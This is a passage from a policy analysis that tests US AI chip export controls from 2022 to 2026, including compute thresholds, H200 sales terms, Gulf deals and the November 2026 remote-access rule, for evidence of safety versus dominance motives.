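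These comparisons suggest that the rule is too broad. The 2023 order also required companies to report large computing clusters, but only those capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 130 times the capacity at which a company now needs a licence to rent computing power to a Chinese company. The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to match its controls on shipments, which is a reason to control rentals but doesn't explain why the threshold should be 12 million.

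Regulators also have good reasons to set the line well below the level they fear. A limit on the number of chips doesn't limit training compute, because a customer can run the chips for longer. The same 760 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in nearly 13 months, or in about half that time with 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs twice as fast.

Training a model to a given level of performance also takes less compute over time. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed halves about every eight months. If that pace continued, in about 17 months 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what 10²⁵ achieves today, and in about three and a half years it would achieve what 10²⁶ achieves today.

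The 760 H100s could train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, in a little over four months. DeepSeek says the model uses 37 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) to process each token, a word or piece of a word, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The strongest reason for a low threshold is that running a model takes much less compute than training it, so a threshold based only on training compute would miss clusters that can run many copies of a stolen model. In its rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power sufficient for "training or running" advanced models. Suppose a company has stolen a dangerous model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 200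 billion operations. Even at 10 percent of full speed, 760 H100s would generate about 375,000 tokens a second, enough for 7,500 copies of the model working at 50 tokens a second each.

The rule is better suited to training models than to running them. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share resources and work as a unified whole. That makes sense for training, where chips have to exchange data constantly. But copies of a finished model can run separately, so a company could spread them across several unlinked data centres and stay under the threshold at each one.

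A cautious safety regulator might therefore choose 12 million TPP, but so might a government that wanted to keep Chinese developers well behind. Since nobody knows where catastrophic risk begins, the number is little evidence of which aim is behind the rule. The restriction to companies from D:5 countries and Macau is better evidence. The November rule partly meets the third test, because its threshold is related to danger but applies only to customers of certain nationalities.

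### A limit just above two products

The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review for chips bound for China if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data in and out of its memory, often determines how fast the chip can run a model, because the chip has to read the model's parameters repeatedly as it generates text. Both measurements therefore have some connection to what AI can do.

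The values are harder to connect to danger. The Bureau of Industry and Security names two chips as examples of what qualifies, Nvidia's H200 and the MI325X from its American rival AMD:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| **January 2026 limit** | **21,000** | **6,500** |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 |

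The TPP limit of 21,000 is less than half a percent above the MI325X's 20,900. That difference has no bearing on catastrophic risk, and a buyer could exceed the B200's speed with two MI325Xs. BIS seems to have decided which products to allow and then set the limits to fit them.

After October 2022, Nvidia designed slightly better chips to fit under the export limit. The January rule already prevents this, because a chip qualifies only if it was on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. BIS therefore doesn't need a tight limit to exclude new designs, though it might argue that any regulator has to draw a line somewhere between existing chips.

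Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that the United States raised tariffs on semiconductors in parallel, using the same performance thresholds as the export controls. If those thresholds marked where serious danger begins, there would be little reason to base a tariff on them.

Setting a threshold to catch particular products is weak evidence of a dominance motive by itself, because regulators with other aims do it too. The October 2022 limit was equivalent to a TPP of 4,800, just below the 4,992 of Nvidia's A100, which BIS wanted to keep out of China. The limits on quantity are stronger evidence. Under the January rule, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what customers in the United States receive. If American sales doubled, China could get twice as many chips, even though higher American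 sales don't make a Chinese model less dangerous.

The January limits do not meet the third test. BIS explains that the conditions should ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". That standard is based on China's position relative to America's, as a dominance-motivated control would be. The rule also keeps a presumption of denial when a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre outside China, even though a model trained in Singapore is no more dangerous than one trained in Shanghai.

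Analysts can also learn from how limits change over time. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. They estimate that the recent change in export policy cuts the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. At that pace, the gap shrinks from about 6.5 years of progress to about 2.6.

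A government that wanted to maintain a lead would raise its limits as its own chips improved. One that feared a particular capability would be more likely to hold or lower them, because algorithms improve each year and the same chip can then train more capable models.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Gupta and Reddie argue that compute thresholds miss much of the AI that matters for security. Chinese firms trained two state-of-the-art models, Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export rules. Narrow systems need far less compute. Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, and runs them on Nvidia boards roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Gupta and Reddie also describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components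 on American and allied destroyers.

DeepSeek's success is partly evidence that compute matters less than regulators thought, but it also shows that the 2022 limits let powerful chips through. The company used Nvidia's H800, which matched the H100's speed but had slower connections to other chips.

The military examples are better evidence against a rival-specific security motive than against a safety motive, because a drone that recognises a tank is a weapon but doesn't pose a catastrophic risk. A small model that helped someone design a pathogen could pose one, and the 2023 order allowed for this by setting a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Regulators can set a lower threshold for a dangerous field, but only if they recognise the danger in time.

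In *Part III* of their study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) answer the objection about efficiency. They argue that better algorithms also help the developers with the most compute, who should still reach new capabilities first. Those developers can then use their models to build defences before anyone with less compute catches up. Regulators would therefore need to govern only the moving frontier, rather than enforce a fixed threshold forever.

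Aarne and Petrie expect governments to keep monitoring and renegotiating the thresholds, and think governments could probably exempt consumer graphics cards. They cite American export controls as evidence that workable definitions exist. After BIS updated its limits in October 2023, widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds, which suggests that the definitions covered the chips people wanted.

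Much of this reply depends on whether defences arrive in time. Software companies can patch a flaw within days, though users may take much longer to install the patch. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. If a small group can eventually train a model that designs pathogens, a large company's two-year head start matters little unless it led to a working defence.

If Aarne and Petrie are right, raising a limit doesn't always indicate a dominance motive, since a safety regulator could raise it because defences had improved. In January, BIS instead cited the national security benefits of American leadership in AI.

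If, as they argue, the largest users of compute reach dangerous capabilities first, a safety threshold should apply to them first, and many of them are American. The American rules of January and November restrict developers who have less compute but don't restrict the largest American clusters. Their argument therefore supports compute thresholds as a safety tool, but not a threshold that exempts the largest users.

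### What a capability trigger would look like

The AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, was the closest American export law came to a trigger attached to the model itself. It added a control on the weights, or learned parameters, of certain advanced closed models. Gupta and Reddie note that training compute was still the main factor in deciding which models were covered. The November 2026 rule removed the category for model weights.

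Developers already use capability triggers in their own safety policies. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical under its Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 version, a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

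A government body could test for such an ability itself, for example by giving a model access to a simulated company network and recording how often the model takes over the network without human help.

A law could use such a test as a trigger. Once a model took over a hardened network unaided in most attempts, its developer would need permission to release it, and any data centre running it would have to meet set security standards. The same requirements would apply to American and Chinese companies, starting with whichever developed such a model first.

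Chip controls can't use this trigger directly, because a customer needs the chips before the model exists. But regulators could record how much compute went into the first models to pass the test, set the chip threshold some way below that level, and lower it whenever a model trained with less compute passed. Outsiders could then check how they chose the threshold. Gupta and Reddie similarly propose continually updated benchmarks that measure dangerous capabilities and guide revisions to the export thresholds.

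Capability tests also have weaknesses. The result of a simulated attack depends on whether the testers switch off the model's safeguards, whether anyone defends the network, and how much access the model has at the start. A legal trigger would have to specify such conditions in advance, or developers could dispute the results. Companies that test their own models also have a reason to understate their capabilities. A test can also come too late, because thieves may steal a model or its developer may use it internally before anyone tests it. Compute is easier to measure beforehand, so it is useful for deciding which models to test, even if it is a poor measure of how dangerous they are.

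A government seeking dominance could also misuse a capability trigger by exempting every model that existed before a certain date, much as the NPT exempted states that already had nuclear weapons. The leading companies would keep their existing models, and the rule would restrict only the companies trying to catch up.

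## Fourth test: whether access is offered, and in exchange for what

A buyer that cannot get chips under a control will want to know what it could do to get them anyway. The fourth test examines the controlling state's answer. An analyst asks three questions:

1. What must the buyer do to get chips or computing power?
2. Would a buyer that did it be less likely to cause a catastrophe?
3. Can any buyer qualify by meeting published terms, or does the state choose whom to deal with?

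### Five kinds of offer

When access is offered in exchange for safe conduct, the buyer lets outsiders evaluate its models, reports serious incidents or keeps its training runs below an agreed size. These terms reduce the danger from any developer, so they suggest a safety motive. But a limit on training also keeps the buyer behind, and if the seller's own developers don't observe the same limit, it may serve mainly to protect their lead.

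Guarantees against diversion are promises that the chips will stay where they are and that certain people won't use them. They fit rival-specific security if they exclude a named country's army and companies. A safety-minded state would also want guarantees, but against thieves and terrorists of any nationality.

A state can also sell access for money, through a fee, a share of revenue or an investment in its economy. A reckless developer pays the same as a careful one, so the payment does nothing for safety. It isn't clear evidence of a dominance motive either, since a state determined to keep a rival behind could lose more from the sale than it earned. Selling for money mostly suggests that officials did not think the chips very dangerous, or that they cared more about the revenue than the danger. But if officials have already approved a sale on other grounds, adding a fee is weak evidence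 of their motives.

A state might offer access in exchange for commercial or political alignment, such as adopting its software, removing a competitor's equipment or supporting its diplomacy. These demands suggest dominance, because a state that wanted others to depend on it would make them. Removing equipment is a partial exception, because the seller may fear that a rival would use it to spy.

Finally, a state may offer no access, which could mean it is imposing an arms embargo, holding back a competitor or withholding something it considers too dangerous to trade.

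An offer of access is weak evidence of a safety motive, because states with other aims also have reasons to make one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70 percent of safety-motivated controls and 60 percent of dominance-motivated ones come with an offer. Finding an offer multiplies the odds of a safety motive by only 70/60, or about 1.2. But suppose that 50 percent of safety-motivated controls and 5 percent of dominance-motivated ones offer access in return for evaluations and incident reports. Finding those terms multiplies the odds by 10.

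### What the United States has asked for

American governments have made four main offers since 2024:

| Offer | What the other side must do | Conditions on how AI is developed |
|---|---|---|
| Validated end-user status for data centres (October 2024) | The operator meets security standards before chips arrive | None directly, though good security makes models harder to steal |
| H20 sales to China (August 2025) | The chip company pays 15 percent of its revenue from the sales | None |
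| H200 sales to China (January 2026) | The importer pays a 25 percent tariff, the exporter certifies that American customers come first, and the buyer screens its own customers | None |
| American AI Exports Program (2026) | The buyer takes a package of American hardware, models and applications | None on the buyer |

**The H20 arrangement** was the clearest case of selling access for money. In August 2025, a month after Washington again allowed H20 sales to China, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their China revenue from the H20 and a comparable AMD chip. The payment required nothing of the Chinese buyers. Its legal basis was also doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for processing licence applications. By that autumn, the government had published no regulation to implement the arrangement.

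**The H200 charge** is instead a tariff on imports, which the Constitution allows. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the looser review policy covers exports from the United States, so the chips have to enter the country first. The importer then pays a 25 percent tariff, an independent laboratory tests the chips, and the exporter ships them to China under licence. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* notes that the tariff exempts chips imported to support America's own technology supply chain, and concludes that the tariff and the licensing rule together carry out the revenue share that President Trump announced in December 2025.

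Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter of its financial year, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If the chips' declared import value was close to their sale price, the tariff on them came to about $600 million.

Officials explained the policy in terms of industry and leadership. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) quoted its head, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule itself refers to the need to maintain America's "technological superiority" (BIS, 2026).

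Guarantees against diversion, such as the buyer's customer screening, are hard to enforce, so the screening is weak support for any claim that Washington is not simply selling access. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that a university with deep ties to China's army bought H200s in October.

**Validated end-user status** is closer to an access bargain. Exporters normally need a separate licence for each sale, but once BIS has checked a data centre under this scheme, they can ship approved items to it under a general authorisation. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*, a note from a trade law firm, explains that operators must meet strict physical and cybersecurity requirements in advance. These requirements reduce the risk that a criminal or a foreign spy will steal a dangerous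 model, but not the risk that the operator's own customer will train one. BIS's reasons were also partly about rivals. In background text reproduced by FR Tracker, it warns that AI is "revolutionizing the military and intelligence capabilities of adversaries".

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 expanded this route and came closest to offering access in exchange for safe conduct. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes it as giving access to companies and countries willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations". But safe conduct was not enough, because BIS's official summary reserved the easier terms for destinations that "do not raise national security or foreign policy concerns". American companies with the broadest approval also had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States, and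 could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside a group of close allies. Even a company with perfect safety practices would have had to obey these limits, so they make more sense as a way to keep computing power in America than as a safety measure.

**The American AI Exports Program** offers access in exchange for alignment with the United States. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a critical Chinese analysis, the Commerce Department invites groups of American companies to propose "full-stack" packages of chips, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications. Some groups must cover every layer and be ready to supply any approved country, while others can form for a particular deal and supply only the parts it requires. The commerce secretary chooses among the groups after consulting the secretaries of state and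 energy.

The government therefore selects the sellers, and the foreign buyer's main obligation is to buy American products. The security measures in a package may protect the buyer, but the buyer does not have to evaluate models or report incidents to get the package. *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (Xiao, 2026) argues that developing countries which join such ecosystems also take on the rules and standards built into them, and that many lack the resources and time to build an independent alternative. Buyers can refuse, however, and a country with no chips of its own may prefer a complete package to separate contracts with many suppliers.

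The United States' chip deals with the Gulf states mixed security conditions with promises of investment. In November 2025 it authorised exports equivalent to as many as 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to two companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates had accepted security conditions, removed Huawei equipment and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI over ten years. Unlike the security conditions, the investment could not prevent the chips from being diverted.

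BIS considered extending this approach to the whole world. According to Fudan University, a draft that leaked in March 2026 would have applied light review to purchases of up to about 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and required the US government's advance approval for larger ones. Above 200,000 chips, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to make a "matching investment" in American AI. Asking for stronger assurances as a cluster grows makes sense for safety, because larger clusters can train more capable models, but asking for more investment does not, because investing in American AI doesn't make the buyer's own cluster safer.

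Saif Khan, a national security official under President Biden, worried that the draft's worldwide scope showed an intention to use it as "negotiation leverage with allies". The administration withdrew the draft within days, and a White House official told Axios that it did not reflect the president's position. The draft is therefore evidence of what some officials wanted rather than of American policy.

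Validated end-user status partly meets the fourth test. It rewards some conduct that makes catastrophe less likely, but not evaluations, incident reports or limits on training. The H20 and H200 sales and the exports programme do not meet the test.

### Beijing's response to the H200 offer

Washington had approved sales of the H200 to ten Chinese companies by May 2026, but Beijing held the purchases back. In July, Chinese officials told leading developers that they could buy limited numbers if they stated how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Officials wanted companies to use the American chips for training and Chinese ones for running finished models. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports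 that Washington had licensed each company for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Later that month, Nvidia told investors it was no longer shipping chips of this generation to China.

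Chinese companies plainly wanted H200s. By the end of October, a server with eight of them cost more than six million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. But Beijing objected to depending on American chips. *Game-changer?* (Feng 2026) cites analysts who thought the July decision would "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while the government continued to pursue self-sufficiency. Beijing's caution is understandable after Washington's reversals over the H20 and Lutnick's remark about addiction.

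An offer of chips gives buyers less reason to change their behaviour if the seller can withdraw it at any time. A state that wanted such changes would have to make the offer dependable, for example by promising several years' supply to any buyer that passed its inspections. Without that commitment, the offer is less useful for safety, whatever the state's motive.

Beijing's reluctance in the H200 episode is weak evidence of how China would respond to a safety bargain, because Washington did not propose one. China might refuse such a bargain too, since inspections would add to its worries about foreign control, or it might accept evaluations if American developers also had to undergo them.

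### Chips as leverage

*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, divides American thinking on AI exports into three strategies. Supporters of control would share the most advanced technology only with a few close allies. Supporters of diffusion would sell it widely before competitors could fill the market. Supporters of a "strategy of leverage" would have Washington negotiate with each country and trade access for concessions.

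The strategy of leverage has a narrow version and a broad one. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI support the narrow version, which would use chips only to spread AI safety and security practices. A country that wanted large amounts of compute might have to:

- report AI incidents;
- protect model weights from theft;
- set up a national AI safety institute;
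- make data centres check their customers' identities; and
- keep a register of advanced chips.

Heim and O'Keefe would generally exempt smaller purchases. O'Keefe wants the required regulations to be "narrowly tailored to prevent global catastrophic risks from frontier AI". A control that offered access on these terms would meet the fourth test if buyers could check that the US government kept its promises.

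In the broad version, Washington could ask for almost anything. Winter-Levy mentions votes at the United Nations, military bases, smaller trade deficits and an end to joint exercises with China. Some of these might be worth having, but none would make an AI system safer. They could also make safety conditions harder to secure, because a buyer that has already given up its Huawei equipment and promised billions in investment has less reason to accept inspectors as well.

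Winter-Levy predicted in December 2024 that the incoming Trump administration would have little interest in spreading safety norms but might use chips to win economic and diplomatic concessions. The Gulf deals support this prediction. He also identified problems that affect both versions of the strategy. If Washington overestimates how much buyers need its chips, they may turn to China, and if it underestimates their need, it gives away a strategic technology for very little. Negotiations cause delays, which annoyed Microsoft when it sought licences for its partnership with the Emirati company G42. And if each country gets a different allowance, the allowances become what one industry source called a "trustometer", a public ranking of how much America trusts each country.

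Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that the chips give Washington much power. Smugglers already supply buyers through third countries. Developers such as DeepSeek have found ways to get more from less hardware. Countries benefit from AI by using it throughout their economies, often through smaller models that don't need the best chips. Allies have also learned not to rely on American policy, because it changes often.

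The unofficial price of H200 servers partly supports this argument. Buyers are paying three times as much as they did a year earlier, which they would not do if smuggling had made the controls useless. The higher price suggests that they would highly value reliable, lawful access, so Washington could use it in bargaining. But Beijing's import limits contributed to the shortage, so the price increase doesn't measure the effect of American controls alone.

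Buyers can also turn to other chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules. A company that can buy billions of dollars' worth of those cards has less reason to accept evaluations in return for H200s. A safety bargain would therefore work best if the seller applied its conditions to total computing power, whichever chips supply it.

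### Renting instead of selling

A seller loses most of its leverage once the buyer has the chip. It can refuse future sales or spare parts, but it can't easily stop the buyer from breaking its promises. A cloud provider keeps its leverage because the chips stay in its data centre and it can cut off a customer's access the same day.

Silicon Ranch's blog post *Export Controls Are AI Safety* suggests that the United States stop selling advanced chips to China but give Chinese companies broad access to cloud computing, with some monitoring for dangerous workloads. The post supports export controls and says they reduce existential risk, but sees no clear safety reason to stop Chinese companies from developing models like today's. It concedes that Beijing or Chinese companies would probably find the arrangement condescending. Chatham House also recommends checks on cloud access, as one of several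 layers of control that allies would run together.

A provider could record how much computing power each customer used and ask for an evaluation when a training run passed a set size. It would be harder to work out what the customer was training, because a run that produces a cyberattack model can look much like one that produces a coding assistant unless the provider inspects the customer's data or tests the finished model. Chinese companies would hesitate to show either to an American competitor such as Microsoft or Google, so an independent evaluator might have to do the checking. As with expiring operating licences, a provider could also cut off a harmless customer during a trade dispute.

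American policy has moved the other way with the November 2026 rule on remote access. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres already renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". But BIS will decide applications case by case. It could approve data centres whose Chinese customers agree to evaluations and incident reports, which would make the rule a partial offer of access in exchange for safe conduct. The rule would serve commercial alignment if BIS instead approved whichever projects bought the most American equipment.

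### When refusing to bargain shows a safety motive

One objection to the fourth test is that a government that truly feared advanced AI would refuse to trade the means of building it, so an offer of access would show that it wasn't very afraid. Some existing weapons controls follow this logic. Article I of the NPT bars the five recognised nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone, whatever the recipient promises in return. The 35 supplier countries in the Missile Technology Control Regime apply a strong presumption of denial to exports of rockets that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and they agree never to export factories for making them.

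The objection is right about some technologies. The NPT itself bans trade in weapons while encouraging trade in peaceful nuclear technology, so the answer depends on what is for sale. A refusal to bargain is good evidence of a safety motive when four conditions hold:

- No inspection or promise could make the buyer's possession of the item acceptably safe.
- The state refuses friendly buyers as well as rivals.
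- It does not sell the same item for money or political support.
- It offers the benefits in a safer form, if one exists.

The weights of a model that could help terrorists design a pathogen might meet the first condition, because a buyer can copy them in minutes and inspectors cannot later confirm that every copy is gone. Chips are easier to bargain over because they have peaceful uses, inspectors can count them, and they eventually wear out. The university's purchase of H200s suggests that inspection in China may not work well now, but that is a reason to ask for better inspection or offer monitored cloud access before giving up on a bargain.

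American policy fails the second and third conditions. The United States refuses to sell Blackwell chips to China but has sold them to companies in the Gulf, and it agreed to sell China the H200 in return for money. The refusal to sell Blackwell chips is therefore better evidence that the motive is security against a particular rival, or dominance, than that it is safety.

A state may also refuse friendly buyers for safety reasons. Winter-Levy reports that some supporters of control fear a race among three, four or more AI powers, because each new competitor would leave the others less time to test their systems. A state acting on that fear would deny large clusters to Saudi Arabia as well as to China. It would also have to explain why it let several of its own companies race each other.

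Private advocates can have mixed motives. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposes selling powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang says that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market. Amodei has long warned of catastrophic risks from AI, but his company also competes with Chinese developers, and Huang's company sells the chips. Amodei's support for a ban would be better evidence of a concern for safety if he also named the inspections or limits that would lead him to support lifting it. Likewise, Congress could strengthen the case that the AI OVERWATCH Act's 18-month ban on Blackwell sales is a safety measure by specifying what a Chinese buyer would have to do to qualify when the ban ends.

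## The tests applied to United States export controls

No US chip rule issued since 2022 fully meets any of the four tests. Two of the tests give nearly the same result for every rule. The test of self-binding mostly doesn't apply, because BIS has no authority over what Americans do with chips at home. The rules fail the test of shared enforcement, because BIS holds almost all the enforcement powers. The rules differ more in their triggers and in what a buyer must do to get a licence.

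### The rules of 2022 to 2025

The October 2022 rule required a licence to send China a chip that had a speed equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. It also covered parts for Chinese supercomputers and equipment for advanced Chinese chip factories. BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial.

The condition on data exchange made some sense as a safety trigger, because the chips in a large training run must constantly share data. But the limits applied only to China, so the rule only partly meets the third test. It does not meet the fourth, because a Chinese developer could not qualify for chips by accepting evaluations or inspections.

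Nvidia responded with chips that were just as fast but had slower connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), issued that October, closed that gap by dropping the condition on connections. It also added a limit on performance density (a chip's TPP divided by its area) so that buyers could not use many small, efficient chips instead. The rule extended licensing requirements to dozens of other countries, and to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau wherever they operated. It gets the same grades as the 2022 rule.

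The official reasons for both rules were mainly military. In a later press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". Officials also cited China's surveillance of its own citizens. Both reasons concern how the Chinese government would use AI.

BIS tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment in December 2024. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*, a law firm's blog post, describes the aim as further impairing China's ability to produce advanced semiconductors with military applications. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The equipment rules partly meet the second test because the Netherlands and Japan license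 their own machines. They do not meet the third because a factory that can make AI chips can also make chips for phones, and BIS withholds the equipment based on where the factory is.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers chips that one company designs and another manufactures. A factory must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise, for example that BIS has approved the designer or that the chip has too few transistors. The rule helps BIS enforce its other limits and sets no separate standard of danger, so it doesn't need its own grades.

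The AI Diffusion Rule, also of January 2025, would have extended licensing worldwide. The United States and 18 allies would have had the easiest access, most other countries would have faced limits on quantity, and D:5 countries would have stayed under a presumption of denial. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that data-centre companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for "universal" approval, while companies from most other countries could get only a narrower "national" one. The rule partly meets the third test, because its control on model weights depended on training compute, and partly meets the fourth, because approved companies had to meet security standards. It does not meet the second, because BIS would have decided who qualified. Its limits on friendly countries such as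 Poland and Switzerland are the best evidence of a dominance motive in any of these rules, though BIS could answer that chips might have reached China through those countries. BIS rescinded the rule before enforcing it.

### The January 2026 rule

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened the controls by allowing case-by-case review of licence applications for H200-class chips. To qualify, an exporter must certify that the sale meets a list of conditions. Otherwise, the presumption of denial still applies. BIS expected to receive about 100 more licence applications a year as a result.

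| Condition | What the exporter must show | Aim it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| American supply | No American order for any of its advanced chips will wait because of the sale, and the sale will not divert factory capacity from American customers | Dominance |
| Volume cap | Shipments to China and Macau are at most half of shipments to American customers | Dominance or rival-specific security |
| End use | No military, military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction use | Rival-specific security |
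| Customer screening | How the buyer keeps out forbidden remote users, with a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places | Rival-specific security |
| Rented computing | Cloud providers and their customers will not pass on trained models without disclosure or approval | Rival-specific security |
| Physical security | How the buyer guards the chips | Rival-specific security or safety |
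| Independent testing | The chips perform as declared | Any of the three, since it enforces the other limits |

No condition concerns the safety of the models the buyer trains, though the one on rented computing comes closest. If the buyer runs a cloud service, the exporter must verify that the buyer and its cloud customers won't transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop them from publishing the model's weights, as many Chinese developers do with theirs.

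A safety regulator might well want to stop the release of a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but the condition applies equally to a harmless translation model. It also lets a company keep a dangerous model and use it internally.

The same condition weakens one possible defence of the rule, that BIS controls chips and leaves models to others. If BIS can attach terms about model weights to a chip licence, it could also require an evaluation before release or a report of serious incidents. The rule's result on the fourth test is therefore "not met" rather than "not applicable".

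The condition on weapons concerns catastrophe, but it repeats older prohibitions that were not written for AI, and it depends on the exporter knowing what the buyer will do. The condition doesn't change the grade on the third test, because BIS based its limits on existing products and American sales.

Before each shipment, an independent laboratory checks the chips' hardware (speed, memory and connections), and it may test only a sample. The laboratory can have no financial stake in the sale. But it must be headquartered in the United States and do the tests there, and BIS can disqualify it "at any time and for any reason". The laboratory is therefore independent of the seller but not of the government, so the rule still does not meet the second test.

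The volume cap covers the period from a product's first American sales to the date of the application. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers by that date, its total for China and Macau could not exceed 500,000. The cap applies to each product separately, and American customers can also buy newer chips that BIS bars from export to China. China's licensed purchases should therefore stay below half of America's, however much both countries buy.

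BIS's stated aims of maintaining "technological superiority" and keeping China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's are both consistent with the cap. The cap has no exception to match BIS's qualification of the second aim, "in a way that would be detrimental to U.S. national security interests". It would limit a film-streaming company as much as any other buyer, even though a defender could argue from that qualification that BIS would not mind a Chinese lead in, say, recommending films.

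BIS also exempted the rule from the president's order on cutting regulation, on the grounds that its "primary direct benefit is to improve national security". That is an odd description of a rule that allows more sales to a rival. The description seems to depend on BIS's view that American leadership in AI is itself a source of security.

### The November 2026 rule

The November rule tightened the controls again. Its main provision requires a licence for data centres that rent out more than 12 million TPP to companies that are headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese.

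The requirement applies if the supplier has "knowledge" of the arrangement. In export law, that includes being aware of a high probability that the arrangement exists, so suppliers have to investigate who owns a data centre's customers. A data centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also removed the usual exemption for foreign goods with a small share of American content, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rule by building the chips into its own servers.

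*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* dates BIS's earlier advice about remote computing to 2009 and 2014. Data centres that relied on that advice have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of the data centres' earlier arrangements "contestable".

A second provision requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.

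The worry about diversion has some basis. The American and Singaporean governments have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). American officials suspect the company of passing Nvidia chips to China.

BIS also tightened the 2025 rule for chip factories. Designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips, which now include the five, have fewer ways to show that their chips are not restricted. The government threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The rule also repeals most of the Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

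The five-country provision makes the first test more informative than it was for earlier rules. BIS cannot limit an American company's data centre in Texas, but it can require a licence for chips going to the same company's data centre in Malaysia, and it chose not to. The exporter's reports help BIS trace the chips but do not limit what the American developer trains, so the rule does not meet the first test abroad.

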